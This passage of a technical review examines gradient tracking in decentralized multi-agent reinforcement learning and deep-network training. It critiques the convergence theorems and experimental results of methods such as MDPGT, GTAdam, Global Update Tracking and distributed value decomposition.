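The third line is the momentum estimate, and $\beta$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the influence of old estimates fades. In the two-action example, suppose the old estimate was 0.30, which is 0.05 too high. With $\beta=0.5$, the new estimate is 0.342 if the agent draws the first action and 0.15 if it draws the second. The average is 0.265, which is 0.025 above the new true gradient of 0.24, or half the old error. An ordinary running average of gradients would also lag behind the policy, but the weighted difference adjusts the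 old estimate for the change in parameters.

If the parameters were fixed, every weight would be 1 and $u_i$ would have a variance of $\beta\sigma^2/(2-\beta)$, which is $\sigma^2/3$ at $\beta=0.5$. Setting $\beta=1$ removes momentum and leaves ordinary policy gradients with tracking.

The fourth line is the usual tracker update with $u_i$ in place of the gradient, so the mean tracker equals the mean of the agents' momentum estimates. Momentum reduces the noise in each agent's gradient estimate over time, and the tracker spreads the result over the network. As in NEXT, each step needs only one round of messages.

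### What the theorem promises

For smooth returns, Jiang and colleagues proved that each of $n$ agents needs on the order of $n^{-1}\epsilon^{-3}$ episodes to bring the expected gradient norm down to $\epsilon$. The team therefore needs about $\epsilon^{-3}$ episodes in total, which matches the best rate they cite for a single learner. Cutting the gradient norm tenfold takes 1,000 times as many episodes.

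This rate requires a batch of episodes for the first gradient estimate. If the agents start from one episode each, the bound rises to $n^{-1}\epsilon^{-4}$, because the theory uses a very small $\beta$ and an error in the first estimate lasts for about $1/\beta$ steps. The recommended batch is only 13 episodes for five agents and 50,000 steps. In a test with five agents, starting with a batch of 4 gave better rewards in the middle of training than starting with a single episode, while batches of 64 and 256 did slightly worse than a single episode. All the batch sizes gave similar rewards after about 60,000 episodes.

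With fixed $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the expected squared gradient norm settles at or below

$$\frac{8\beta\sigma^2}{n}+\frac{204\,\lambda^2\beta^2\sigma^2}{(1-\lambda^2)^3}.$$

As in the bound of Xin and colleagues, differences between the agents' objectives affect only a term that fades during training. The other two terms come from noise, and a smaller $\beta$ reduces them. But the theorem ties $\beta$ to $\alpha^2$, so reducing $\beta$ also slows learning. The bound on $\sigma^2$ grows as $1/(1-\gamma)^4$, so raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by 10,000.

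The most questionable assumption is that one bound covers the variance of the importance weights for every pair of policies. Jiang and colleagues argue that Gaussian policies with a fixed spread satisfy this assumption because the variance is then finite. It is finite for each pair, but no single bound holds for all pairs. If the means of two such policies differ by $d$ standard deviations at every step, the average squared weight over $H$ steps is $e^{Hd^2}$. Over 50 steps, this is 1.6 for $d=0.1$ and about $5\times10^{21}$ for $d=1$.

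The algorithm only compares consecutive policies, and small steps keep these close together. But averaging can still move an agent's policy far, even when $\alpha$ is tiny, if its parameters differ from its neighbours'. Starting all agents from the same parameters, as MDPGT does, helps prevent this, and logging the weights during training would show when it happens.

The constants also put the theorem far from practice. Its step-size condition implies $\beta\le0.025$ on any network, while the main experiment used 0.5. On a ring of five agents with equal weights, the $\epsilon^{-3}$ guarantee holds only after about 88,000 steps, even if the importance weights add no variance.

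### The same method without the tracker

Jiang and colleagues also built a version called MDPG, which has the same momentum estimate and parameter averaging but follows $u_i$ directly instead of a tracker. Comparing the two isolates the effect of tracking.

In the test, a cooperative navigation task, five agents moved on a two-dimensional grid, each towards its own goal. An agent's reward was minus its distance from the goal, less a penalty of 1 for a collision. Training lasted 50,000 episodes of 50 steps, with five random seeds. The two versions performed alike at first, but from about 15,000 iterations on, the tracked version earned higher rewards, which also varied less. Both versions did much better than ordinary policy gradients with plain averaging, so momentum accounts for much of the improvement over that baseline.

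The extra experiments weaken the case for tracking:

| Task | Agents | Tracked version compared with untracked |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation on a grid | 2 and 3 | Similar |
| Navigation on a grid | 5 | Better from about 15,000 iterations |
| Navigation on a grid | 10 | Similar, after 25,000 episodes |
| Movement along a line | 5 | Worse |
| Movement along a line | 10, 20 and 30 | Similar or slightly better |

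Jiang and colleagues conclude that tracking becomes more useful as the number of agents grows. They expect that training for 50,000 episodes would have widened the gap with ten agents, but they didn't run that experiment.

This explanation has a problem. All the runs in the table except the five-agent grid run used fully connected networks, and Jiang and colleagues don't say which network that one used. If every agent gives all agents equal weight, the fifth line of the algorithm sets every agent's parameters to the exact average plus $\alpha$ times the mean tracker. The mean tracker equals the mean of the $u_i$, so the tracked and untracked versions make identical updates from the same samples, and any difference between them would be due to chance. The comparison can measure the effect of tracking on a fully connected network only if the weights are unequal.

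With five agents, MDPGT achieved similar rewards on ring, fully connected and bipartite networks. This is only weak evidence that the network's structure doesn't matter, because even a five-agent ring mixes quickly, with $\lambda\approx0.54$ for equal weights.

Setting $\beta$ to 0.2 or 0.3 made learning faster but less steady. With high values, the method behaved like ordinary policy gradients, and 0.4 and 0.5 were the best compromise. The remaining-error bound does not predict the unsteadiness at low values, since it always improves as $\beta$ gets smaller. One possible reason for the unsteadiness is that errors from poor importance weights stay in the estimate longer when $\beta$ is small.

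The comparison is still more informative than most because it changes only the tracker. It gives evidence of a moderate gain late in training on one small task, but the gain did not appear reliably in the related tasks.

### When agents average separate policies

MDPGT also has a modelling problem. Jiang and colleagues define the joint policy as a product of separate policies, each with its own parameters, and aim to find the best combination of them. But the algorithm averages agent 1's parameters with agent 2's, as if they were copies of one policy.

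Agent $i$'s gradient also leaves out how its actions affect the other agents, because it multiplies only the agent's own return by the gradient of its own action probabilities. Suppose each of two agents can take an action that raises its own return by 1 and lowers the other's by 2. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities that they take it.

| | Change per unit of $p_1$ | Change per unit of $p_2$ |
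|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's return | 1 | −2 |
| Agent 2's return | −2 | 1 |
| Average return | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Each agent's own gradient is +1, so the mean tracker points towards taking the action. Both agents learn to take it every time and lose 1 per round, although they would lose nothing if neither ever took it. They agree perfectly throughout, but tracking only helps them agree on this worse policy.

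The proof avoids this because its formula for an agent's episodes contains only that agent's own actions. This formula is correct if each agent has a separate environment and all the agents are learning one common policy. It is also roughly correct for the navigation task, where agents affect one another only through collisions that penalise both agents.

Agents that share an environment can instead each keep a copy of all $n$ policies. Agent $i$ acts with its own policy from its copy, but multiplies its return by the gradient for all agents' actions. This gives a whole row of the table, and averaging the rows gives the correct team gradient. Averaging parameters also makes sense, because the copies describe the same $n$ policies.

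However, the vectors become $n$ times longer, so five policies of 10,000 parameters each require vectors of 50,000 numbers. Every agent must also observe all actions and learn the others' policies. Until the agents' copies agree, the team's behaviour matches no single copy, so the sampled gradients are slightly biased.

The other solution is to keep each agent's policy local. According to *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), when each agent follows its own part of the joint gradient, the agents together follow the full gradient. If their rewards are private, the agents can share a critic, as in the method of Zhang and colleagues.

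*Distributed Neural Policy Gradient Algorithm for Global Convergence* (Dai, Mo and colleagues, 2025) extends that approach to neural-network critics and policies. Agents average their critic parameters over one-way links that change with time, but each updates its own policy without sharing its parameters. The policy parameters therefore have no consensus bias for gradient tracking to remove. In a robot path-planning simulation, the algorithm's results were close to those of a centralised algorithm.

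### Natural gradients

An ordinary policy gradient depends on how the parameters happen to encode the policy. In the two-action example the gradient is $p(1-p)$, which is only about 0.01 when the agent picks the good action 1% of the time, exactly when it has most to learn. A natural gradient corrects for this by measuring how far a step changes the action probabilities. It multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher matrix,

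$$F=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi\,(\nabla\log\pi)^\top\big].$$

Here $F=p(1-p)$, so the natural gradient is 1 for every $p$.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Decentralized Natural Policy Gradient with Variance Reduction for Collaborative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, added this to the momentum estimate and tracker of MDPGT. In a shared environment, each agent keeps a copy of all the policies. The method, MDNPG, updates the parameters by

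$$x_i^+=\sum_jw_{ij}\big(x_j+\alpha\,F_j^{-1}y_j^+\big).$$

Each agent rescales its tracker rather than its local gradient, for the same reason that Bo and Wang clip the tracker. The agents estimate different Fisher matrices, so their local gradients would no longer cancel at the common optimum if they were rescaled.

Chen and colleagues estimate $F$ from a single episode. An episode of $H$ steps gives a matrix of rank at most $H$, far below the number of parameters in a neural network, so the matrix has no inverse. Adding a small multiple of the identity matrix makes it invertible and also satisfies the theorem's assumption about $F$.

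The guaranteed rate is again $n^{-1}\epsilon^{-3}$, with even larger constants. For five agents that average exactly, the stated result begins to apply after about $5\times10^{10}$ steps.

In experiments with five agents, MDNPG beat MDPGT and a method called value propagation on the navigation task, whether the network was a ring, fully connected or bipartite. MDNPG and MDPGT both use trackers, so the comparison between them supports natural gradients rather than tracking.

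A second experiment is more relevant to tracking, because the agents had separate environments and a real common policy to find. Each of the five agents had its own 10 × 10 grid with a goal and obstacles. Chen and colleagues compared the two tracked methods with the plain-averaging method of Zeng and colleagues, which adds a bonus for randomness (entropy) in the policy. These are average returns over 100 episodes, after training on a ring:

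| Policy | Grid 1 | Grid 2 | Grid 3 | Grid 4 | Grid 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists, each in its own grid | 7.64 | 5.93 | 6.76 | 9.25 | 2.50 | 32.08 |
| MDNPG | 7.94 | −17.93 | 6.74 | 9.25 | 4.42 | 10.43 |
| MDPGT | −7.50 | −18.82 | −7.04 | −3.37 | −20.25 | −56.98 |
| Plain averaging with entropy bonus | 0.51 | −11.82 | −0.22 | 2.89 | −19.46 | −28.10 |

MDNPG matched or beat the specialists in four grids but failed in the second. MDPGT did worse than plain averaging in every grid, despite its tracker. The entropy bonus may explain this, because it keeps agents exploring. Any benefit from the tracker was smaller than the effect of the other differences between the two methods, but the result doesn't show that tracking is harmful.

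### Safety constraints

*Decentralized Policy Gradient Descent Ascent for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) presents a method called Safe Dec-PG. It is designed for agents that share an environment, have private rewards, and must meet safety constraints that depend on everyone's actions.

A standard way to handle such limits is to give each constraint a multiplier. If agent $i$ must keep a safety score $C_i$ at or above $c_i$, the agents look for

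$$\max_x\min_{\nu_1,\dots,\nu_n\ge0}\;\frac1n\sum_i\Big(J_i(x)+\nu_i\big(C_i(x)-c_i\big)\Big).$$

The multiplier $\nu_i$ rises while the agent's score is below its limit and falls once the score is above it. A higher multiplier gives safety more weight in the policy gradient. With a limit of 10, a score of 7 and a multiplier step size of 0.001, one step raises the multiplier by 0.003.

Jiang and colleagues list Safe Dec-PG among the methods that use gradient tracking and give its complexity as $\epsilon^{-4}$, with no speed-up from adding agents. Lu and colleagues also reported numerical results that favoured the method.

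*DePAint* (Hassan, Wadith and colleagues, 2023) added momentum and a second kind of limit, the peak constraint, which must hold at every step, whereas an average constraint applies to the discounted total over an episode. It converts peak constraints into average constraints by subtracting a large number $M$ from the safety score whenever an agent breaks its peak limit.

This doesn't fully enforce the peak limit, because the average constraint applies to expected scores. If $M=100$ and the policy has a margin of 10, it can break the limit at the start of one episode in ten and still satisfy the average constraint.

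DePAint uses one tracker for the policy parameters and another for the multipliers, and averages both with neighbours. Averaging the policy copies is justified, but the multipliers belong to different constraints. Once the agents settle on a common multiplier, the second tracker ensures only that the average of $C_i-c_i$ is not negative. Two agents with lower limits of 10 and scores of 13 and 7 would satisfy this, although the second is below its limit. Keeping each multiplier private would avoid the problem, and agents would send one fewer vector.

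Hassan and colleagues compared DePAint on a ring with CMIX, a centralised method for the same two kinds of constraint. They report that DePAint obtained more reward than CMIX with four and five agents. They also plotted the agents' summed safety scores, but a sum can't show whether each agent stayed within its own limit.

One of their two tasks is hard to interpret because, in the predator-prey game as they describe it, each capture gives the predator 1 and the prey −1, so the average reward that the team is meant to maximise is always zero. In their ablation, removing momentum slowed learning, but both versions kept the tracker. They take the $n^{-1}\epsilon^{-3}$ rate from Jiang and colleagues, whose theorem covers maximisation but not a problem that also minimises over multipliers.

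*A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (2024) criticises an earlier decentralised method for constrained problems because its agents share parameters and converge to a common policy, which assumes that they are all alike.

### Tracking action values for many tasks

In *Federated Natural Policy Gradient and Actor Critic Methods for Multi-task Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Cen and colleagues (2023) avoid several of these difficulties by tracking something other than a sampled policy gradient. Their agents have identical environments but private rewards, and look for one policy that maximises their total reward. Hospitals might do this to find a common treatment policy without exchanging patient data.

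For a policy with a separate entry for each state and action, a natural-gradient step multiplies each action's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the action's value $Q(s,a)$, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The agents need the average of their $Q$-functions to take this step, so each estimates it with a tracker. In every step, an agent averages the logarithm of its policy with those of its neighbours' policies and adds a multiple of its tracker.

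Averaging log-probabilities gives the geometric mean of the probabilities, which is then normalised. If two agents choose one of two actions with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5, their averaged policy chooses it with probability 0.75, whereas the arithmetic mean would be 0.7.

Because all agents have the same dynamics, the average of their $Q$-functions under a common policy is the $Q$-function for the average reward. The main analysis assumes that agents evaluate their policies exactly, so it involves no sampling noise or importance weights. Yang and colleagues showed that the rates still hold when evaluation errors are small.

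Unlike the bounds for MDPGT and MDNPG, which concern the gradient norm, these concern the distance from the best achievable return. Without regularisation, the number of iterations needed to bring the average gap down to $\epsilon$ is of order

$$\frac{\lambda\sqrt n\,\log|\mathcal A|}{(1-\gamma)^{9/2}(1-\lambda)\,\epsilon^{3/2}}+\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2\epsilon},$$

where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions. The first term is the cost of the network and vanishes when agents average exactly. On any other network, a tenfold reduction in the gap eventually takes about 32 times as many iterations, against 10 times for a central learner. The number of states doesn't appear, whereas Yang and colleagues describe the corresponding bound of Zeng and colleagues as very pessimistic for large problems.

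Adding an entropy bonus of weight $\tau$ makes convergence linear, but to the best policy for the modified objective. The permitted learning rate is of order $(1-\gamma)^7(1-\lambda)^2\tau/(\lambda n)$. Ignoring constants, this is about $2\times10^{-11}\tau$ for $\gamma=0.9$ and the ring of 16 agents, so reducing the error by a constant factor would take more than $10^{10}$ iterations.

Yang and colleagues also give an actor-critic version that learns from samples and uses function approximation. Each agent needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-7/2}$ samples, compared with $\epsilon^{-3}$ for the best centralised result they cite. The paper is theoretical, so it does not show how much the tracker would improve on plain averaging of the same policies in practice.

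## Using tracking with deep networks

Most of the methods so far take plain gradient steps. Practitioners usually train deep networks with momentum or with Adam, which combines momentum with dividing each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. Agents can apply either method to their local gradients before tracking, or to the trackers afterwards. The order hardly matters with momentum, but with Adam the wrong order brings back a bias that tracking cannot remove.

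### How momentum amplifies the bias

The simplest combination has no tracker. Each agent keeps a decaying sum of its own gradients and follows that:

$$u^{+}=\beta u+\nabla f(x),\qquad x^{+}=Wx-\alpha u^{+}.$$

With the usual choice of $\beta=0.9$, $u$ grows to $1/(1-\beta)=10$ times an agent's gradient if that gradient stays constant. This speeds up training when all agents' gradients point the same way. But the local gradients are also constant and nonzero where plain averaging settles. Momentum multiplies them by ten there too, so the agents settle where plain averaging would with ten times the step size.

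For the two agents with gradients $x$ and $3(x-4)$, whose common optimum is 3, the resting points at $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=0.9$ are:

| Method | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 2.31 | 3.23 |
| Plain averaging with local momentum | 0.75 | 3.75 |
| Plain averaging with quasi-global momentum | 2.31 | 3.23 |
| Tracked momentum | 3 | 3 |

Quasi-global momentum, a method from 2021, builds $u$ from how far the agent moved after averaging rather than from its gradients. It speeds agents up as ordinary momentum does when they all drift in one direction. The momentum fades to zero when they stop, so it adds nothing to the disagreement, though the ordinary consensus bias remains.

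In this example, a step size ten times smaller would also undo the amplification, but that may not be enough in practice. In *Momentum Tracking*, Takezawa, Bao and colleagues (2022) tuned the step size separately for each method, and local momentum still did worse than no momentum when the agents' data were very uneven. Momentum also does not replace bias correction. *On the Limits of Momentum in Decentralized and Federated Optimization* (2025) proves that classical momentum does not remove the effect of heterogeneity when agents take turns participating in a fixed cycle.

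### Tracking before or after processing

Momentum Tracking puts the momentum into the tracker in place of the gradient, as MDPGT does with its reweighted estimates:

$$u^{+}=\beta u+\nabla f(x),\qquad y^{+}=Wy+u^{+}-u,\qquad x^{+}=Wx-\alpha y^{+}.$$

The mean tracker now equals the mean momentum, so the earlier argument about resting points still holds. For any $\beta$, the agents can come to rest only at the common optimum.

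Agents could instead track their raw gradients and apply momentum to the tracker. On a fixed network, this gives exactly the same parameters if every stored quantity starts at zero, because tracking and momentum are both linear operations and can be applied in either order. If the network changes between steps, the two versions differ somewhat.

Adam isn't linear. It keeps running averages of the gradient, $m$, and of its square, $v$, and steps in proportion to $m/\sqrt v$. When a gradient is steady, this ratio is close to 1 or −1 whatever the gradient's size. In the line of three agents, the gradients at the optimum are 4, 1 and −5. Adam would turn them into 1, 1 and −1, which no longer sum to zero. Agents that tracked these processed updates would leave the optimum, 4, and head for 3, which is agent 2's private optimum. The two agents in the earlier example would do worse, because their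 processed gradients cancel everywhere between 0 and 4 and so wouldn't move them towards their joint optimum, 3.

The remedy is to track first and rescale afterwards, for the same reason that Bo and Wang clip the tracker and not the local gradient. Carnevale, Farina and colleagues (2020), in *GTAdam*, let each agent track raw gradients in the usual way and compute both of Adam's averages from its tracker:

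$$\begin{aligned}m_i^{+}&=\beta_1m_i+(1-\beta_1)\,y_i,\\ v_i^{+}&=\min\{\beta_2v_i+(1-\beta_2)\,y_i^2,\;G\},\\ x_i^{+}&=\sum_jw_{ij}x_j-\alpha\,\frac{m_i^{+}}{\sqrt{v_i^{+}+\epsilon}}.\end{aligned}$$

The square, the minimum and the division apply to each parameter separately, $G$ is a large cap, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. At the common optimum all trackers are zero, so $m_i$ is zero and the parameters do not change. Agents can have different values of $v_i$, but this only gives them different step sizes.

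With exact gradients, $v_i$ shrinks along with the trackers, and the denominator falls towards $\sqrt\epsilon$. At the usual $\epsilon=10^{-8}$, the effective step size near the optimum is $10{,}000\,\alpha$, so a value of $\alpha$ that works early in training may be far too large at the end. Gradient noise prevents this by keeping $v_i$ well above zero.

Carnevale and colleagues proved linear convergence for strongly convex objectives, exact gradients and small enough step sizes. Their main theorem also allows the objectives to change over time, as they do in reinforcement learning. It bounds the total excess loss by terms that depend on the starting point and on how much the local gradients and the common optimum change between steps. If those changes die out, the average excess loss goes to zero. If the objectives keep changing at a steady rate, the bound on the average never falls below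 a fixed level.

For noisy gradients and non-convex objectives, the theory of tracked momentum is stronger than that of tracked Adam. Takezawa and colleagues' bound for Momentum Tracking holds for any $\beta$ below 1 and has no heterogeneity term, whereas the known result for quasi-global momentum includes a heterogeneity term and covers only $\beta$ below 0.05. *Improved Convergence for Decentralized Stochastic Optimization with Biased Gradients* (2026) extends the analysis of tracked momentum to biased gradients. According to *Compressed Decentralized Momentum Stochastic Gradient Methods for Nonconvex Optimization* (2025), its tracked momentum method does not require bounded gradients, but its adaptive method would still require them if tracking were added.

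The evidence that momentum helps comes from experiments, and none of the analysis above explains why it does. The bound for Momentum Tracking is smallest at $\beta=0$, and one of its terms is over 100 times as large at $\beta=0.9$.

Weight decay pulls parameters towards zero to limit overfitting. If agents add it to their gradients, Adam rescales it too, so parameters with large gradients decay less. *Resilient Decentralized Wireless Federated Learning via Gradient Tracking with AdamW* (2026) therefore combines tracking with AdamW, a version of Adam that applies the decay separately. The tracker does not need to include the decay, since every agent follows the same decay rule.

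### Image classification with Momentum Tracking

Takezawa and colleagues tested their method in 2022 on a ring of eight agents. They limited each agent to images from a few of ten classes and averaged the results over three seeds. These are test accuracies in per cent on CIFAR-10, for a small network (LeNet) and a much larger one (ResNet-34):

| Method | LeNet, 10 classes per agent | LeNet, 4 classes | ResNet-34, 10 classes | ResNet-34, 2 classes |
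|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 63.1 | 47.6 | 93.4 | 64.1 |
| Gradient tracking | 62.3 | 61.8 | 85.1 | 75.9 |
| Local momentum | 72.9 | 38.8 | 95.8 | 27.7 |
| Quasi-global momentum | 72.4 | 55.3 | 95.6 | 77.4 |
| DecentLaM | 73.2 | 63.1 | 95.9 | 89.2 |
| Momentum Tracking | 72.9 | 70.7 | 95.0 | 89.9 |

The results with LeNet match the theory. Tracking makes almost no difference when the data are even and adds 14 points when they are uneven. Local momentum adds about 10 points on even data but loses 9 on uneven data. Momentum Tracking keeps the gain from momentum in both cases.

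With ResNet-34 on even data, where there is almost no bias to remove, gradient tracking without momentum scored 8 points below plain averaging. Adding momentum closed almost all of the gap. The gap may have arisen because extra noise in the trackers forced a smaller step size, but this is a guess.

Momentum Tracking does not beat the other methods on uneven data as consistently as claimed. With ResNet-34 and four classes per agent, DecentLaM, which modifies the momentum update instead of using a tracker, scored 95.2 against Momentum Tracking's 94.4. With two classes per agent, the difference between the two methods is smaller than the variation between DecentLaM's runs. Momentum Tracking's advantage over DecentLaM is clearer with LeNet and four classes per agent, and with VGG-11 and two classes, where it scored 87.0 against 85.2.

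### Global Update Tracking

Adding a tracker doubles the traffic between agents. *Global Update Tracking* (Aketi, Hashemi and Roy, 2023) proposed a method, GUT, in which each agent sends only one vector per step. Every agent stores copies of its neighbours' parameters, or just their weighted sum. Each neighbour $j$ then needs to send only its latest update $y_j$, which the agent uses both to update what it has stored and as the tracking message.

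What GUT tracks is the whole change in an agent's parameters, including the part due to averaging. Aketi and colleagues show that this amounts to plain averaging with a correction $b$:

$$x^{+}=Wx-\alpha(g+\mu b),\qquad b^{+}=-\frac1\alpha\Big[(2W-I)(x^{+}-x)+\alpha g\Big].$$

Here $\mu$ sets the strength of the correction, and the corrections always sum to zero over the agents. Despite its name, the method doesn't remove the consensus bias. When the parameters stop changing, the second equation gives $b=-g$, and the first becomes

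$$x=Wx-\alpha(1-\mu)\,g.$$

This is the resting point of plain averaging with a step size $1-\mu$ times as large. The convergence theorem requires $\mu$ to be below about 0.023, so GUT removes at most about 2% of the bias under the theorem's conditions. The bound therefore still contains the heterogeneity term.

The accuracy gains were nevertheless large. With 16 agents on a ring, a ResNet-20 network and uneven CIFAR-10 data, the results over three seeds were:

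| Method | Vectors sent per step | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 1 | 72.2 ± 2.4 |
| Gradient tracking | 2 | 80.6 ± 2.4 |
| GUT | 1 | 81.9 ± 2.0 |
| Plain averaging, local momentum | 1 | 79.9 ± 1.7 |
| GUT, local momentum | 1 | 80.0 ± 1.7 |
| Plain averaging, quasi-global momentum | 1 | 84.2 ± 2.1 |
| GUT, quasi-global momentum | 1 | 86.4 ± 0.4 |

GUT and gradient tracking perform too similarly to rank, but GUT needs half as much communication. Local momentum slightly lowers GUT's accuracy, while quasi-global momentum raises it by more than 4 points. Local momentum did help plain averaging in these experiments, unlike in Takezawa and colleagues' tests on very uneven data. Whether it helps or harms therefore depends on the data, the network and the tuning.

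If the resting bias hardly changes, the gain must come from something else, plausibly faster agreement during training. Without gradients, the update becomes $x^{+}=Wx+\mu(2W-I)(x-x^{-})$, where $x^{-}$ is the previous value. This is averaging with its own momentum. In simulations on rings of 64 to 256 agents, it reached agreement sooner than ordinary averaging. However, Aketi and colleagues did not isolate this effect in training. They tuned $\mu$, and the values they tested with quasi-global momentum went no higher than about 0.08.

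GUT also needs memory for two more vectors the size of the model. Agents update their stored copies by increments, so one lost message leaves a copy wrong from then on unless the sender resends it.

Newer work on the same benchmark has moved further from trackers. In *DPA* (Ghaderyan and Werner, November 2026), each agent has a working copy of the model and a smoother copy that averages the working copies over time. The agent computes its gradient at a point between the two and keeps a quasi-global momentum buffer, which it never sends. The full method sends both copies at every step. A variant sends only one vector per step, and uses every fifth step to average the smooth copies instead of computing a gradient.

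With 16 agents on a ring, the most uneven data and the same total communication, the full DPA method beat the strongest baseline by 7.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 16.0 points on CIFAR-100. The comparison included gradient tracking, Momentum Tracking and GUT with quasi-global momentum. DPA's convergence bound depends on heterogeneity, unlike the bounds for gradient tracking and Momentum Tracking, so removing the bias exactly has not proved necessary for the best accuracy in image classifiers.

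### Value decomposition over a network

*Distributed Value Decomposition Networks with Networked Agents* (Varela, Sardinha and Melo, 2025) presents DVDN (GT), the main test of gradient tracking in deep reinforcement learning. The agents all receive the same reward, but each sees only part of the environment. They learn action values and have no separate policy network.

Value decomposition approximates the value of the team's joint action by a sum of individual values:

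$$Q(o,a)=\sum_iQ_i(o_i,a_i),$$

where $o_i$ is what agent $i$ observes. Each agent can then choose its own best action without considering every combination. The original method, VDN, trains all the networks centrally to make the sum accurate. Varela and colleagues show that agent $i$ then updates its network with the joint temporal-difference error, $\sum_j\delta_j$, and not with its own error $\delta_i$.

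Suppose three agents have errors of 2, −1 and −1. Independent learners would all change their estimates, but VDN would change nothing, because the errors sum to zero and the prediction for the team is already right.

Without a central trainer, the agents have to estimate the joint error. In DVDN, each agent averages its error with its neighbours' errors once per batch and multiplies the result by the number of agents, $n$. If the three agents are fully connected, they all get the correct value, 0. In a line they get 3, 0 and −3, which is further from the correct value than their own errors were. One round of averaging therefore gives a crude estimate on a sparse network, and multiplying by $n$ magnifies the remaining disagreement.

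DVDN (GT) adds a common set of network weights for agents with the same observations and actions. For every batch, agent $i$ does the following:

1. It computes its temporal-difference errors, averages them with its neighbours' and multiplies by $n$.
2. It computes the gradient $g_i$ of the squared result, treating the neighbours' contribution as fixed.
3. It averages its tracker with its neighbours' trackers and adds the change in $g_i$ since the last batch.
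4. It averages its weights with its neighbours' weights and takes an Adam step along its tracker.

As in GTAdam, the tracker is applied before Adam. GTAdam's guarantees don't apply here, because the objective isn't convex and the gradients are noisy. The agents store past episodes in a replay buffer and start with the same list of random indices, so they always draw the same episodes and average errors from the same moments. The communication graph changes at random but stays connected.

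### Results on ten tasks

Varela and colleagues used ten tasks from three simulators. In foraging, agents on a grid collect food, some of which they can load only by cooperating. In the particle tasks, agents guard a landmark (Adversary), spread out over several landmarks (Spread) or chase a faster prey (Tag). The other four tasks simulate teams of wheeled robots and drones.

Each method had ten runs of five million steps per task. At 41 points during training, the researchers measured the average return over 100 episodes per run. The score is the highest of these 41 averages, so it measures the best moment of training, not the end. Higher is better in every row:

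| Task | Independent learners | DVDN, separate weights | DVDN (GT) | VDN, shared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, easy | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Foraging, medium | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Foraging, hard | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Adversary | 9.26 | 10.05 | 8.66 | 8.73 |
| Spread | −135.8 | −137.4 | −131.6 | −141.5 |
| Tag | 23.0 | 31.4 | 16.0 | 23.2 |
| Arctic Transport | −43.5 | −37.6 | −49.5 | −28.6 |
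| Material Transport | 12.8 | 18.1 | 17.3 | 21.9 |
| Predator Captures Prey | 130.7 | 133.0 | 124.4 | 125.3 |
| Warehouse | 22.0 | 28.7 | 29.5 | 28.8 |

Varela and colleagues report that DVDN (GT) outperforms independent learners in five of the ten tasks, but the table shows six: the three foraging tasks, Spread, Material Transport and Warehouse. Their ranking requires a statistical test as well as a higher mean, so one of the six could have counted as a tie. But the 95% intervals of the two methods don't overlap in any of the six, so five looks like a miscount. DVDN (GT) loses in the other four tasks, and the intervals overlap only in Adversary.

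The gain is most consistent in foraging, where sharing weights centrally also helps. In the medium task, central sharing raises VDN's score from 0.64 to 0.79, and sharing over the network raises DVDN's from 0.62 to 0.72. These results are consistent with identical agents benefiting from pooled experience.

Differences in settings make the comparison with independent learners harder to interpret. In foraging, Varela and colleagues tuned DVDN (GT) but took the settings for independent learners from an earlier benchmark, with 64 hidden units per layer instead of 128. The independent learners also chose a random action 5% of the time during evaluation, while DVDN (GT) never did. In the robot tasks, DVDN (GT) acted at random 5% of the time and independent learners did not. The difference in random actions alone could explain some of the gain in foraging and some of the loss in Arctic Transport.

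### What the ablation shows

Varela and colleagues ran an ablation on DVDN (GT), removing tracking, or the averaging of temporal-difference errors, or both, to see what each contributes. Removing both leaves independent learners with the same settings as DVDN (GT). This avoids most of the problem with settings, but "tracking" here includes averaging the weights, so the test can't separate the tracker's effect from that of plain averaging.

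In the medium foraging task, tracking contributed the most. In Spread, tracking and the averaging of errors both helped, and they worked best together. In Material Transport, the gain came from averaging errors, and the text says that tracking made performance slightly worse. The figure's caption contradicts this, saying that both parts improve results in all three tasks and do better combined. The text is more specific and agrees better with the main results for Material Transport, where DVDN scored 18.1 without tracking and 17.3 with it.

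Tracking helped on its own in the easy foraging task, and adding it to error averaging improved results in the hard one. Results were less favourable in the remaining particle and robot tasks. Tracking alone did worse than independent learners in Adversary and Tag, and adding it to error averaging lowered performance in both. Tracking alone also lowered performance in Arctic Transport, Predator Captures Prey and Warehouse, though combining it with error averaging helped in Warehouse. Outside foraging, Spread is the only task in which tracking alone clearly improved on no communication.

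Small differences in the ablation are weak evidence. It used five runs per variant and took the best checkpoint and its neighbours, for 25 data points in all. Checkpoints from the same run are similar, so the intervals are narrower than five independent runs can justify.

### Possible reasons for the losses

Chance may partly explain the result in Tag. The three runs that Varela and colleagues used to choose the settings averaged 23.2, level with both baselines, and they suggest that their protocol is at fault rather than the method. But they chose those settings because the three runs had gone well, which biases that average upwards. The ten fresh runs give a fairer estimate, and their interval, from about 11.6 to 20.1, still lies below the independent learners' score.

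DVDN scored much higher with separate weights because two predators ran away while the third repeatedly bumped into the prey, which stood still. The prey's policy was fixed, and its training had not included such behaviour. Agents with separate weights may find such unusual divisions of labour more easily, but no experiment tested this.

Varela and colleagues attribute the poor results on the robot tasks to differences between the agents. Arctic Transport has two drones, a robot that is fast on ice and another that is fast on water, but tracking pulls all four towards one policy. They suggest tracking only within groups of similar robots. However, centralised VDN with shared weights had the best score in the table for Arctic Transport. A common network can evidently handle the different roles, so sharing weights can't be the whole problem.

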